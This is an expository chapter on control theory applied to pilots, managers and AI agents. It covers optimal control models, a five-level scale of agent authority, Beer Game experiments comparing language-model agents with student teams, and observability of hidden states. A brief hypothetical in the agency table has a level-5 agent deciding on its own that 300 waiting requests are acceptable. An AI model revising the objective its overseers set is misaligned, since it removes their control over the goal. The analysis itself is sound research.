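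### A person who estimates before acting

The crossover model describes a person correcting one error with one stick, but many controllers watch several things at once and have to infer what they can't see. Kleinman, Baron and Levison published the *optimal control model* for such cases in 1970. It assumes that a well-trained, well-motivated person performs as well as human limitations allow. Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, list these limitations as a delay, errors in reading the display and errors in carrying out the intended movement.

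In the model, the person perceives a late and noisy version of each displayed quantity y:

yp(t) = y(t−τ) + v(t−τ)

where v is random noise. A *Kalman filter*, which combines a forecast with a measurement and gives more weight to the more reliable of the two, turns these perceptions into an estimate of the state as it was τ seconds ago. A predictor then brings the estimate up to date. Finally, a feedback law multiplies the updated estimate x̂ by fixed gains ℓ to produce the action u:

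τN·(du/dt) + u = −ℓ·x̂ + vm

Here τN is a short lag in the person's movements and vm is the noise in carrying them out.

The team leader of the refund department might go through the same steps when deciding how many requests to close. Yesterday's backlog report arrives this morning and shows a backlog 60 above normal. The team leader had expected 40 above normal, and knows that the report often counts cases twice. If the variance of the report's errors is three times that of the forecast's, the Kalman filter moves the estimate a quarter of the way from 40 to 60, which gives 45. Since then, the clerks have closed 10 more cases than usual, so the estimate for this morning is 35. With a gain of 0.4, the team leader asks for 14 extra closures. The clerks may manage 12 or 16, and the difference from 14 corresponds to vm.

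Kleinman and Baron included vm because, without it, the modelled person knows every past action exactly and can sometimes work out part of the state perfectly by adding up those actions and ignoring the display. No real pilot can do this. A team leader at the shop would be doing the same thing if they assumed that the clerks had carried out every instruction exactly and stopped reading the backlog report.

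The gains depend on what the person wants. The model assumes that the person minimises a weighted sum of the mean squares of the displayed quantities, the control action and its rate of change. The experimenter can sometimes set the weights, for example by telling people to minimise the squared error. In other cases people use their own. Kleinman and Baron give the example of a helicopter pilot who has to stay above a fixed spot but also, without being told to, avoids pitching the aircraft too sharply. The analyst then has to find the weights by asking the pilot or by fitting the model to the pilot's behaviour.

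They compared the model's predictions with measurements of people in simple tracking tasks, averaged over three or four people at a time, and reported "remarkable agreement". But if an analyst has fitted the weights to someone's behaviour, a good fit isn't strong evidence that the person was optimising. The convincing test is whether the same weights predict what the person does when the task changes.

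### From pilots to production managers

The economist Herbert Simon brought this mathematics into management with *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (1952), which treated a factory's production rate as something that a servomechanism could control. A servomechanism is a device that uses feedback to make a position or speed follow a command. Simon showed how to study the stability of such a system and constructed a cost criterion for comparing decision rules. The criterion applies to any rule, whether a manager or a machine follows it.

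Warehouse stock accumulates the difference between production and sales, so it behaves like the point on the instructor's screen when the stick controls the point's speed. Suppose a manager raises weekly production by a fifth of any shortfall in stock, and the change takes four weeks to reach the warehouse. If she ignores what she has already ordered, her loop has exactly the form of the crossover model, with ωc = 0.2 radians per week and τ = 4 weeks. Then ωcτ is 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees, so her phase margin is 44 degrees, slightly more than the pilot's. If the delay doubles to eight weeks, ωcτ rises to 1.6, just above the limit of π/2 (about 1.57), and her stock will swing more and more widely.

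The calculation assumes the manager's rule is fixed, although she might notice the swings and change it. Simon and Holt (1954) treated servomechanism theory as one of several approaches to production decisions, alongside the calculus of variations and forecasting techniques, and expected the most practical rules to come from combining them.

### An AI agent as memory, observations and a policy

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write an AI agent in much the same form as the pilot. The agent acts on four kinds of information: its observations y, its memory m, the results z that its tools return, and the messages r that it receives from people or other agents. Together these make up the information I. A *policy* π, which is a rule for choosing actions, turns this information into an action:

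u(t) = π(I(t−τ); θ, ζ)

The delay τ is the time the agent takes to compute its decision, θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and ζ describes the goal. A second equation updates the memory from its previous contents and the new information.

At the refund department, the observation might be a backlog of 250 cases. The memory might contain a note that the clerks rushed through 150 cases on Monday, so complaints will probably follow. A forecasting tool might predict a quiet week, and the head of customer service might have sent a message asking for no overtime. The agent uses all this to decide to close 110 cases.

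Each part has a counterpart in the optimal control model. The memory corresponds to the pilot's estimate, the computing time to the reaction delay, and the policy to the feedback gains. But Kleinman and Baron could write down every step between the display and the control stick. An agent's memory is usually text, and a language model both updates it and acts on it, so nobody can write out the policy as a short formula. A modeller can therefore use Eslami and Yu's equation to identify what to look for in an agent, but can't use it to predict what the agent will do until someone has measured its policy or put limits on it.

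One way to distinguish autonomy from agency is to call a system autonomous if it chooses its actions without outside help, and to say it has agency if it can also change how it chooses them. By these definitions, a thermostat is fully autonomous but has no agency, because its rule never changes.

### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu rank agents by what each agent has the authority to change while it is running. An agent at each level can also do everything the lower levels allow. The table applies these levels to the refund department and also shows which assumption of classical control theory each level removes.

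| Level | What the agent may change | At the refund department | Assumption removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Closes a fixed share of any excess backlog | None |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Learns how large the share should be | The control law stays the same over time |
| 3 | Which of several ready-made strategies or tools it uses | Switches between an ordinary plan and a rush plan | A single control law applies, or someone outside the loop decides when to switch |
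| 4 | How the parts of the process are connected | Adds a second check before each refusal | The diagram stays the same |
| 5 | The goal and the design | Decides that 300 waiting requests are acceptable | Someone else sets the objective |

Control theorists already have methods for parameters that drift, systems that switch and diagrams that change. Eslami and Yu argue that these methods usually treat the changes as coming from outside the loop. An agent makes the changes itself, in response to the same measurements it is trying to control, and it may make several kinds at once. Changes that are harmless separately can cause instability when combined.

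They express this as a *stability budget*. Suppose that errors die out at a rate γ when the agent changes nothing and acts without delay. The loop is certain to be stable if

γ > Lθ·ρ + Ld·η + β·τ + (ln νσ)/Tσ + (ln νc)/Tc

Each term on the right is the damage done by one kind of freedom or delay. The agent adapts its parameters at a rate of up to ρ, changes its goal or design at a rate of up to η, and has a total delay of up to τ. It waits an average of at least Tσ between changes of strategy and at least Tc between changes to the diagram. The other constants measure how damaging each of these is.

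Eslami and Yu tested the budget in a simulation of a small linear system that switched between two control laws, each stable by itself. They let the parameters adapt but left the goal fixed, and counted each switch as a change of both strategy and diagram.

| | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of adapting parameters | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
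| Total cost | 0.392 | 5.271 |
| Available (γ) | 0.609 | 0.609 |

The errors died out when the system could switch every 4 seconds, but grew without limit when it could switch every 0.4 seconds. An agent that always picks whichever strategy looks best at the moment can therefore destabilise a process that any one of its strategies would have kept under control.

The budget guarantees stability when the agent stays within it, but an agent that exceeds it may still be stable. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the remaining margin a reliable early warning of instability, but they base this on only two simulations, one that stayed within the budget and one that exceeded it almost ninefold. The simulated system contained no language model, and they acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for one.

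A simple remedy for rapid switching is to use separate thresholds for starting and ending the rush plan. The agent could start the rush plan when the backlog rises above 230 and return to the ordinary plan only when it falls below 170. If the backlog never changes by more than 20 a day, at least three days must pass between switches. The same gap between thresholds would help a team leader who keeps changing plans.

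Eslami and Yu designed the levels for AI, but people fit into them too. A pilot getting used to a new aircraft is at level 2. A manager who reorganises the department is at level 4, and one who renegotiates the target is at level 5. This matters when an organisation compares a person with an agent, because the two may have different authority. An agent that can only set the daily number of closures doesn't replace a team leader who could also add a second check, even if both would choose the same number every day.

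### When a person and an agent are interchangeable

With a shared description, an analyst can calculate once whether the loop is stable, and the answer holds for any controller with the same gain and delay. The organisation can compare a team leader and an agent on the same measure, such as the mean squared difference between the backlog and 200. It can also estimate the effect of replacing one with the other before trying it on real customers.

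All of this depends on the interchangeability assumption, which requires a stable policy, a given goal and known inputs. A *stable policy* is a rule for choosing actions that stays the same for as long as the analysis is meant to apply.

Trained operators can have a stable policy, but only under narrow conditions. McRuer and Krendel's results apply to someone who has practised until their performance hardly varies, controlling a machine that doesn't change and tracking a target whose movements keep the same statistical properties. McRuer and Krendel warn that their description of the operator is valid only for the specific situation, and that new conditions require a new description.

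Suppose engineers measure the instructor when the stick controls speed, and build a program that has the same delay and responds in proportion to the error. The program can replace the instructor without changing the analysis. Then a fault makes the stick control acceleration instead. The instructor will start reacting to how fast the error is changing, as in the table of stick movements, while the program will keep reacting to the error itself. The machine now adds up its input twice, which alone makes the response 180 degrees late, and the delay makes it later still. The phase margin is therefore negative at every gain, so the loop is unstable however strongly the program responds. The two controllers matched in every test because the engineers never tested them with this fault.

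Researchers have tried to model how a human pilot adapts. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), the simulated pilot adjusts until pilot and machine together follow the crossover model. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) covers the harder case where the machine's controller also adapts, so the simulated pilot, who reacts late, has to predict a changing system. Something similar will happen in an organisation where a manager and an AI agent both learn from the same results.

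The evidence on managers is more mixed. For routine decisions, some do seem to follow rules that a control engineer would recognise. *Application of Discrete Variable Servo Theory to Inventory Control* derives a reorder rule that minimises the variation in stock in a simple case, and reports that people already use this rule, among others, in such situations. *Manual control models of industrial management* argues that the theory of human operators should apply to managers, but points out that real production systems have many loops on several levels, and that the people who run them divide their time among these loops. A manager's response to the backlog may therefore depend on what else happened that day.

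Managers also change the loops. *Control as an Organizational Process*, a study of one industrial plant, found that feedback on performance and objectives influenced both how executives planned routine work and how they reorganised their own functions. Routine planning could have a stable policy, but reorganising is a level 4 change, after which the analyst has to draw a new diagram.

In laboratory experiments with simulated stocks, Diehl's *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989) could not show that the length of the delay affected how well people did. If people had kept the same gain, a longer delay should have made their swings worse. They may have changed their rules to suit the delay, as pilots do, or other mistakes may have hidden its effect. In either case, an analyst could not safely apply a gain measured at one delay to another.

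A language-model agent is easier to keep constant than a manager, because a company can use the same model version and instructions for a year. But the agent's memory keeps growing. The same backlog of 250 may lead to 110 closures in January and 130 in March because the agent has accumulated different notes. A modeller who includes the memory in the agent's state can say that the policy hasn't changed, while an analyst who compares only backlogs with closures will see it drift. Eslami and Yu warn that memory can cause drift if nothing limits it. An organisation that wants to rely on its agent's policy therefore has to test the agent both with an empty memory and with the memory it will have after months of work.

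The goal is easiest to specify in the laboratory, where the experimenter tells the pilot to keep the error at zero. Even there, people may add their own aims, as the helicopter example shows. Managers often have to negotiate their goals, which was Hofstede's objection to the whole approach. Agents usually receive their goals in words, and an instruction such as "keep the queue short but treat customers fairly" doesn't determine how many extra days of waiting a fairer decision is worth. Eslami and Yu include a term for this kind of ambiguity in their equations but set it to zero and leave it for later work, so their stability results apply to an agent that understands its instructions perfectly.

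*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes people and machines with the same loop of input, reference and output, but argues that people can adapt their purposes while machines apply a purpose given to them by training or design. An agent at Eslami and Yu's level 5 doesn't fit this distinction because it revises its own objective. Whether an agent's goal is "given" therefore depends on its authority as well as on how its makers built it.

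Inputs are the easiest requirement for organisations to overlook. The instructor in the experiment had only the error on the screen, but a pilot in the air also feels the aircraft move. Schrills and Franke describe an emergency care case in which an algorithm predicts from health data what resources a patient will need, while the staff also know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more. They present their model as a conceptual framework that still needs testing, but the staff in the example clearly have an input that the algorithm lacks, like the service desk manager who hears news at the counter. A company can at least record every text an agent receives. However, an agent that reads complaints as well as counting them may respond to their wording, so a log of the daily count would be an incomplete record of its inputs.

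A modeller of the refund department might reasonably treat the team leader and the agent as interchangeable for an ordinary month in which both pursue the same target, can see only the backlog and can set only the number of closures. The assumption becomes doubtful when the shop starts selling a new kind of product, because one of them might change the rule while the other keeps it.

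## Putting people and AI agents in the same position: evidence from the Beer Game

Organisations rarely have a manager and an AI agent do the same job under the same conditions, so their records can't show whether one could replace the other. Researchers can create those conditions in the Beer Game, a supply-chain simulation from the 1960s that business schools still use for teaching.

In the Beer Game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders more from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order or brew. Orders take time to reach the supplier, and the beer takes about two more weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock usually costs a player $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1.00. The players cannot talk to one another, and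 only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Each player is a controller who tries to keep a stock near a target. Incoming orders are the disturbance and outgoing orders are the correction, so one player's correction becomes the next player's disturbance. A person, a formula or an AI agent can hold any of the four positions.

The game is famous for the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders swing more widely at each stage further from the customer. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) express the effect as the variance of a player's orders over the weeks divided by the variance of the orders that the player receives. The effect is present if this ratio is greater than 1.

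### Sterman's ordering rule

John Sterman, a management scholar at MIT, used the game to find out what rule people follow. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), he analysed 11 games with 44 players, who were students and business executives. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight a week from the fifth week on. The teams' costs were on average about ten times those of his benchmark, a formula with the cheapest settings he could find. The formula was

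O = max(0, D + α(S′ − S − βL))

where O is the player's order and D is the demand the player expects. S is the stock, counted as negative if the player owes beer, and L is the *supply line*, the goods already ordered that have not arrived. S′ is the target for the stock and the counted part of the supply line together. The gain α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct in one week. The number β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account.

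Sterman then fitted the formula to each person's orders. On average α was about 0.26 and β about 0.34, so a typical player corrected about a quarter of the shortfall each week but counted only about a third of the beer already on its way.

A low β causes trouble even if the player does everything else well. Suppose a retailer has 12 cases in stock and sells and receives four a week. From week 1, customers buy eight a week. The supplier delivers every order in full three weeks after it is placed. Two players expect sales to stay at eight and correct the whole shortfall at once (α = 1). One wants 12 cases in stock and ignores the supply line (β = 0). The other counts the whole supply line (β = 1) and wants 28 cases in total: 12 in stock and two earlier orders of eight on their way.

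| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the supply line: stock | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Ignores the supply line: order | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts the supply line: stock | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Counts the supply line: order | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In week 2, the first player has four cases, eight fewer than she wants, so she orders 16. She doesn't account for the 12 cases she ordered in week 1, which already included four to make up for part of this shortfall. She makes the same mistake in weeks 3 and 4, and by week 7 she has 32 cases, 20 more than she wants. Her supplier sees orders climb from 4 to 20 and then stop, although customers have bought a steady eight cases a week.

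The second player also orders 20, but only once. Eight cases cover the week's sales, four restore the stock, and eight fill the supply line, which has to be larger because sales are higher. So the delay produces some bullwhip even when a player makes no mistake, but the long swing afterwards comes from ignoring the supply line.

### Showing players each other's stock

Sterman's players didn't know whether the rise in demand would last, so some overreaction was reasonable. Croson and Donohue (2006) removed this uncertainty in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*. Their players knew that customers would buy a random number of cases between zero and eight each week. With such demand, a player can keep a fixed target and reorder whatever the last customer took, which passes the variation up the chain without adding to it. The bullwhip effect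 still appeared, and Croson and Donohue attributed part of it to players giving too little weight to the supply line.

They also let some teams see every member's stock and incoming beer. This reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it, according to Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), who later repeated the experiment with language models in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. The benefit is modest enough that experiments can miss it. When Davis and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with people at two American universities, sharing this information made a statistically significant difference at only one of them.

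### Costs of agents and student teams

Long and colleagues gave all four positions to language-model agents. Each agent read its own stock, the beer it owed, the order that had just come in, and its latest order and delivery, then replied with the amount to order. Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times and compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

| Who held the four positions | Average total cost over 20 weeks |
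|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| A small Qwen model | 728 |
| The Qwen model, with current customer demand and a spending limit | 652 |

The last row is the basis for their headline claim that agents can cut costs by up to 80% compared with people. (They call the model Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the table of costs, so it is unclear which one did so well.)

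The human average cost is high because four or five of the 11 student teams did very badly. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920. Costs for the 11 ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, with a median of 1,735, so the typical student team did better than the average game played by GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. The best student team slightly beat the average of the Qwen model without its extra help. The few very bad human results are a good reason to prefer the agents if a company mainly fears disasters, but a weaker one if it already has a competent planner.

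### Do agents order more steadily than people?

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared the variance of orders placed by people and by two pairs of models. Each pair had an ordinary model and one trained to reason at length (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5). Each set-up consisted of 32 games of 20 weeks, with random demand between zero and eight. The human figures come from the replication by Davis and colleagues.

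| | Mean variance, no sharing | Median, no sharing | Median, stock information shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People (UT Dallas) | 8,434 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People (UW–Madison) | 1,148 | 30.9 | 19.8 |

All four models produced the bullwhip effect. Jiang and colleagues also report that the agents' orders varied much less than people's. This holds for extreme orders, but for typical orders it holds only for some models. A few people who placed enormous orders pushed the human means into the thousands. By the median, the two reasoning models are clearly steadier than both groups of people, DeepSeek-V3 is only slightly steadier than the steadier group, and GPT-4.1 falls between the two groups.

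The agents also made people's main mistake, which is to give too little weight to cases already on order. Jiang and colleagues fitted an equation adapted from Sterman's to the agents' orders. A player who counts the supply line properly should respond equally to a case in stock and a case on order, because either one reduces the need to order more. In every set-up, the agents responded less to cases on order, even when they could see everyone's stock. Sharing stock information therefore made orders steadier but didn't correct the mistake. A formula that tracked recent demand and subtracted incoming shipments showed no significant bullwhip effect and no sign of the mistake.

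Order variance was lower for all four models when agents could see the whole chain. But those agents were also told to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others had to decide solely on local information, so some of the improvement may come from the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result from 11 models, none of them a reasoning model. With 11 teams per condition and 48 weeks per game, sharing significantly reduced order variance for only two of the models, or three according to the paper's appendix. For Qwen-32B, the variance tended to rise. Zhang and colleagues counted a result as significant only if chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01). Croson and Donohue's original result with people would not have met this threshold, since Jiang and colleagues give it as p = 0.028. Nor would the results for three of the four models that Jiang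 and colleagues tested. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, although the rise for Qwen-32B is a real difference.

### Different orders from the same demand

An agent can also be inconsistent from one game to the next. Suppose it orders eight cases every week in one game and twelve every week in another, although customers buy the same amounts in both. Jiang and colleagues' measure would not detect this inconsistency, because the orders do not vary within either game. The inconsistency would still make planning harder for a factory manager who had to supply the agent.

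Long and colleagues measured this by running the same 25-week game 30 times with the same demand.

| | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| The Qwen model | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

They call the growth of this inconsistency *agent bullwhip*. For the Qwen model, the retailer's order in a given week was almost the same in all 30 games, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely. The differences also grew over the weeks, because an early difference in orders changes the stock the agent sees later.

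To separate the two sources of variation, they split the variance of an order q into two parts:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first part is how much the average order changes when customer demand D changes. The second is how much orders still vary when demand stays the same. They call this variation *decision bullwhip* when it increases further up the supply chain. They then fixed customer demand at four cases every week, which made the first part zero. Orders still varied, and the variation still increased further up the chain.

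A simple model shows how a little inconsistency becomes a lot. Suppose each player forecasts demand and orders enough to bring stock and supply line up to a multiple θ of the forecast, give or take a random amount. Let λ be the weight that the forecast gives to the newest order. Long and colleagues prove that random variation that enters at one stage grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

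for each stage above it. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If all four players are equally inconsistent, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³, or about 28, times that of the retailer's. The calculation needs only the size of the random amounts, so it applies equally to four inconsistent people.

The usual way to reduce the randomness in a language model's answers is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, and the orders varied about as much as before. A vote of 100 should remove most of the chance from a single decision, so the agent's most common answer probably changes a good deal when its situation changes slightly. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy, which is the first requirement of the interchangeability assumption.

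Two other remedies worked better. A limit on each agent's total spending reduced the Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its variation between games from 26% to 12%. But Long and colleagues set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real company would have to guess. Training the model on simulated games, using the pooled experience of all four positions, reduced its average cost to 952 and its variation to 13%. Training a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone gave worse results than no training.

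It is unknown whether a person is more consistent than an agent. The costs of the 11 student teams have a standard deviation of about 90% of their average, far more than any agent's. But the teams were made up of different people, whereas all 30 GPT-5 mini games came from the same model. Measuring one person's consistency would require someone who could play the same game 30 times without remembering it. Agents can therefore vary less than a group of people and still be too inconsistent for a company to rely on any one of them to do the same thing twice.

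### What the game shows about interchangeability

Results from the Beer Game support describing people and agents with the same equations, because both tend to give too little weight to the supply line and both produce the bullwhip effect. An analyst who knows a controller's β can predict overshoot without knowing whether the controller is a person or an agent. Changing the information or the ordering rule might also steady orders more than replacing a person with an agent that makes the same mistake.

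But two controllers are interchangeable only if they make every choice with the same probability, which requires more than a shared tendency. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one would have to shift one set of orders to turn it into another. In their version of the Beer Game, every model's orders were noticeably far from people's. For Llama 70B, more than 70% of the distance came from the difference in spread rather than the difference in average. A company that used such agents to test a warehouse would prepare for the wrong range of orders even if the average were right.

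People and AI agents also fail in different ways. Some student teams ran up enormous costs, but Long and colleagues found that two models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Zhang and colleagues found that agents near the factory could destabilise the chain even when those near the customer used the shared information well. They also found that agents sometimes cited uncertainty about the future to justify repeating the same order week after week, and the more an agent did this, the less its orders resembled people's.

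People and agents differ most in how they respond to changes in the experiment. Showing people figures on the supply line usually helps them, but Long and colleagues found that it helped agents little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Giving GPT-4o mini five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how it fluctuated cut the model's costs by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with this information than with the current week's demand alone.

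The wording of the goal matters too. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents told to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. The variance of orders at the factory grew 109-fold with risk-neutral agents and more than 54,000-fold with risk-averse ones, which kept ordering extra beer for safety. Sharing information helped the risk-neutral and risk-averse agents, but it made the orders of risk-seeking retailers and wholesalers more variable. A manager told to avoid running out would probably also order more, but none of these experiments gave people the same instructions, so there is no human figure to compare.

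A controller's performance also depends on its neighbours. Jiang and colleagues put one reasoning model in a chain of ordinary models. When it was the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, its own costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. A company that tested an agent in one of these positions and measured only that position's costs would have approved it. None of these four groups put people and agents in the same chain, so we can't tell from their results what happens when an agent replaces only one of four managers, which is where many companies would start.

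### From the game to a real organisation

Hofstede's objection to feedback models mostly does not apply to the Beer Game. The players know the goal and exactly what each mistake costs, and they can count everything that affects their score. In Ouchi's terms, the organisation can measure the output and knows how the work produces it. A stockroom that reorders standard parts is similar enough to the game for the results to be useful there. The refund department is too different, because it cannot count the wrong refusals it never discovers.

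The game also fixes the controllers' authority, since a player can only choose how much to order. Real managers can also telephone the supplier, ask a customer whether a large order is a mistake, find a faster haulier or argue that the price of a shortage is wrong. The experiments therefore compare people and agents on the part of a manager's job that is easiest to hand over. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students, but that result applies to the game, where managers cannot use most of their experience.

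The agents' scores may also reflect prior knowledge of the game. Long and colleagues told each agent that it was playing the Beer Distribution Game and used the classic pattern in which demand rises from four to eight. Textbooks and articles have described this pattern for decades, so a language model may have learned it in training, whereas the students may have met it for the first time. Random demand, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, is a fairer test because there is no pattern to remember.

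A company can still use the method on its own work. It could rebuild a past year of its orders as a simulation, let its planners and the agent play it with the same information and authority, and run the agent many times on the same demand. It should then change something, such as a delivery time or the instructions, and compare the planners and the agent again. It should examine the worst results as closely as the average. Every player in the game has an accurate count of the stock, but in a real department the first problem may be that neither the planners nor the agent can see what they are supposed to control.

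## Checking what the controllers can see

The agent in the refund department receives a daily count of the backlog. Neither it nor the team leader receives a count of the customers whom the clerks have wrongly refused and who haven't complained yet. Either might still be able to work out that number from the backlog count, because some of those customers come back and join the queue. Control theory has a test for whether this is possible.

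### Kalman's definition and the rank test

A system is *observable* if someone who knows its equations and inputs can work out its state from a finite series of measurements. The idea dates from 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* how to reconstruct quantities that can't be measured from those that can. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, later defined a system as completely observable if no description of its state separates off a group of variables that affect neither the other variables nor the measurements. The engineer Gilbert (1963) pointed out that a system with such a group can behave in ways that never show up in its outputs.

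Rutgers' *Controllability and Observability*, a set of lecture notes, derives a test by counting equations. Suppose the state x consists of n numbers and

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

where u is the input, y is the measurement, and the matrices A, B and C contain fixed coefficients. Anyone who knows these matrices and the inputs needs only the starting state, because the first equation then gives every later state. Each measurement supplies an equation for the starting state. After subtracting the known effect of the inputs, the first measurement equals C times the starting state, the second equals CA times the starting state, and so on up to CA^(n−1). The equations have a single solution if the matrix with the rows C, CA, …, CA^(n−1) has rank n, which means that n of its rows are independent of one another. Later measurements can't raise the rank, because their rows are combinations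 of the earlier ones.

The state of the refund department consists of two numbers, the backlog (x1) and the undiscovered wrong refusals (x2), both counted as departures from their normal levels. Two measurements should therefore be enough. The table shows how much x1 and x2 each contribute to those measurements.

| | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's backlog | 1 | 0 |
| Tomorrow's backlog, after adding back the extra closures | 1 | a |

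Here, a is the share of wrongly refused customers who complain each day. The two rows are independent unless a is zero, so the department passes the test if any of these customers complain.

If a is zero, the second row repeats the first. Two departments with the same backlog will then have identical queues on every later day, however many cases the clerks close, even if one has 50 undiscovered wrong refusals and the other has 5,000. An AI agent that reads the count has no advantage over the team leader, however capable it is, because the count contains no information about the wrongly refused customers.

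*When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* gives an equivalent test. A linear system is unobservable if some pattern in its state keeps its proportions over time and contributes nothing to the measurement. When *a* is zero, a surplus of wrong refusals is such a pattern, so the system is unobservable.

The agent could still keep a running total of wrong refusals. If it believes that one closure in ten is a wrong refusal, it can add 10 for every 100 closures. But the total depends entirely on that assumed rate. If the clerks actually get three in ten wrong, the agent will never be able to tell from the backlog that its total is too low.

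Engineers sometimes accept a weaker property, *detectability*, which requires only that the unstable parts of the state be observable. Suppose a fifth of the wrongly refused customers give up each day and none complain. The backlog still doesn't show how many remain, but any initial mistake about their number shrinks as they give up, so an agent that knows the error rate will end up with the right number. The department is therefore detectable, even though the customers who gave up don't get their money back.

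### Passing the test and still seeing badly

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, and a yes can be worth very little. Rearranging the department's first equation gives an estimate from two mornings' counts:

x2(t) = (x1(t+1) − x1(t) + u(t)) / a

After the rush described earlier, the backlog rose from normal on the first morning to 1 above normal on the second, with no extra closures. With a = 0.2, the formula gives 1/0.2 = 5, the correct number of additional wrong refusals.

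That calculation assumed exactly 90 new requests arrive every day. If 100 arrive instead, the backlog rises by a further 10 and the agent mistakes the extra requests for complaints. Its estimate is wrong by 10/0.2 = 50 customers. If only one in a hundred of the wrongly refused customers complains each day, a is 0.01 and the same 10 requests produce an error of 1,000. The department passes the rank test in both cases.

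More days of data improve the estimate, as long as the swings in new requests are independent. If the swings are typically about 10 requests a day, a month of counts reduces the typical error at a = 0.01 from 1,000 to about 210. At a = 0.2, the typical error falls from 50 to about 30 and then stops falling, because almost all of these customers have complained within two weeks. These are errors in estimating the number at the beginning of the period, so the agent gets the better estimate late.

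An easier improvement would be to label complaints when they arrive, so that ten extra refund requests are no longer mistaken for complaints from a hidden group of 50 people. Labelling would not help customers who never complain, but it would help the team leader and the agent equally, and probably more than replacing one with the other.

### Assumptions behind the test

The test assumes the equations are right, so it can't show that they are. Suppose the department receives a steady 10 complaints a day. These could come from 50 wrongly refused customers, if a fifth of them complain each day, or from 100, if only a tenth do. A steady queue looks the same in both cases. How quickly complaints arrive after a rush would give the modeller some evidence about *a*.

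Under Leveson's conditions for control, a controller needs a model of the process. Salgado-Criado (2025) points out in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that an AI controller learns its model of the environment implicitly during training. But Kalman proved that even a complete record of how a linear system's outputs respond to its inputs identifies only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable. If a is zero, the equation x1(t+1) = x1(t) − u(t) predicts every backlog perfectly and leaves out the refused customers. An agent trained only on the department's counts could therefore forecast the backlog perfectly without having any model of the people it harms.

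The test also treats C as fixed, so it assumes that a given count always means the same thing. Suppose the clerks begin to attach complaints to the original, closed requests. The complaints no longer lengthen the queue, and the agent's estimate of wrong refusals falls although nothing has improved. Such changes can happen without anyone intending them, but some are deliberate. *How will we course correct?*, a chapter in a management textbook from Queensland University of Technology, gives the example of Volkswagen, which falsified its emissions reporting.

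People can also make a measure useless while reporting it accurately. QUT mentions sales teams whose employers rewarded numbers, not ethical conduct. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. His death rate is correct, but it no longer indicates how well he operates.

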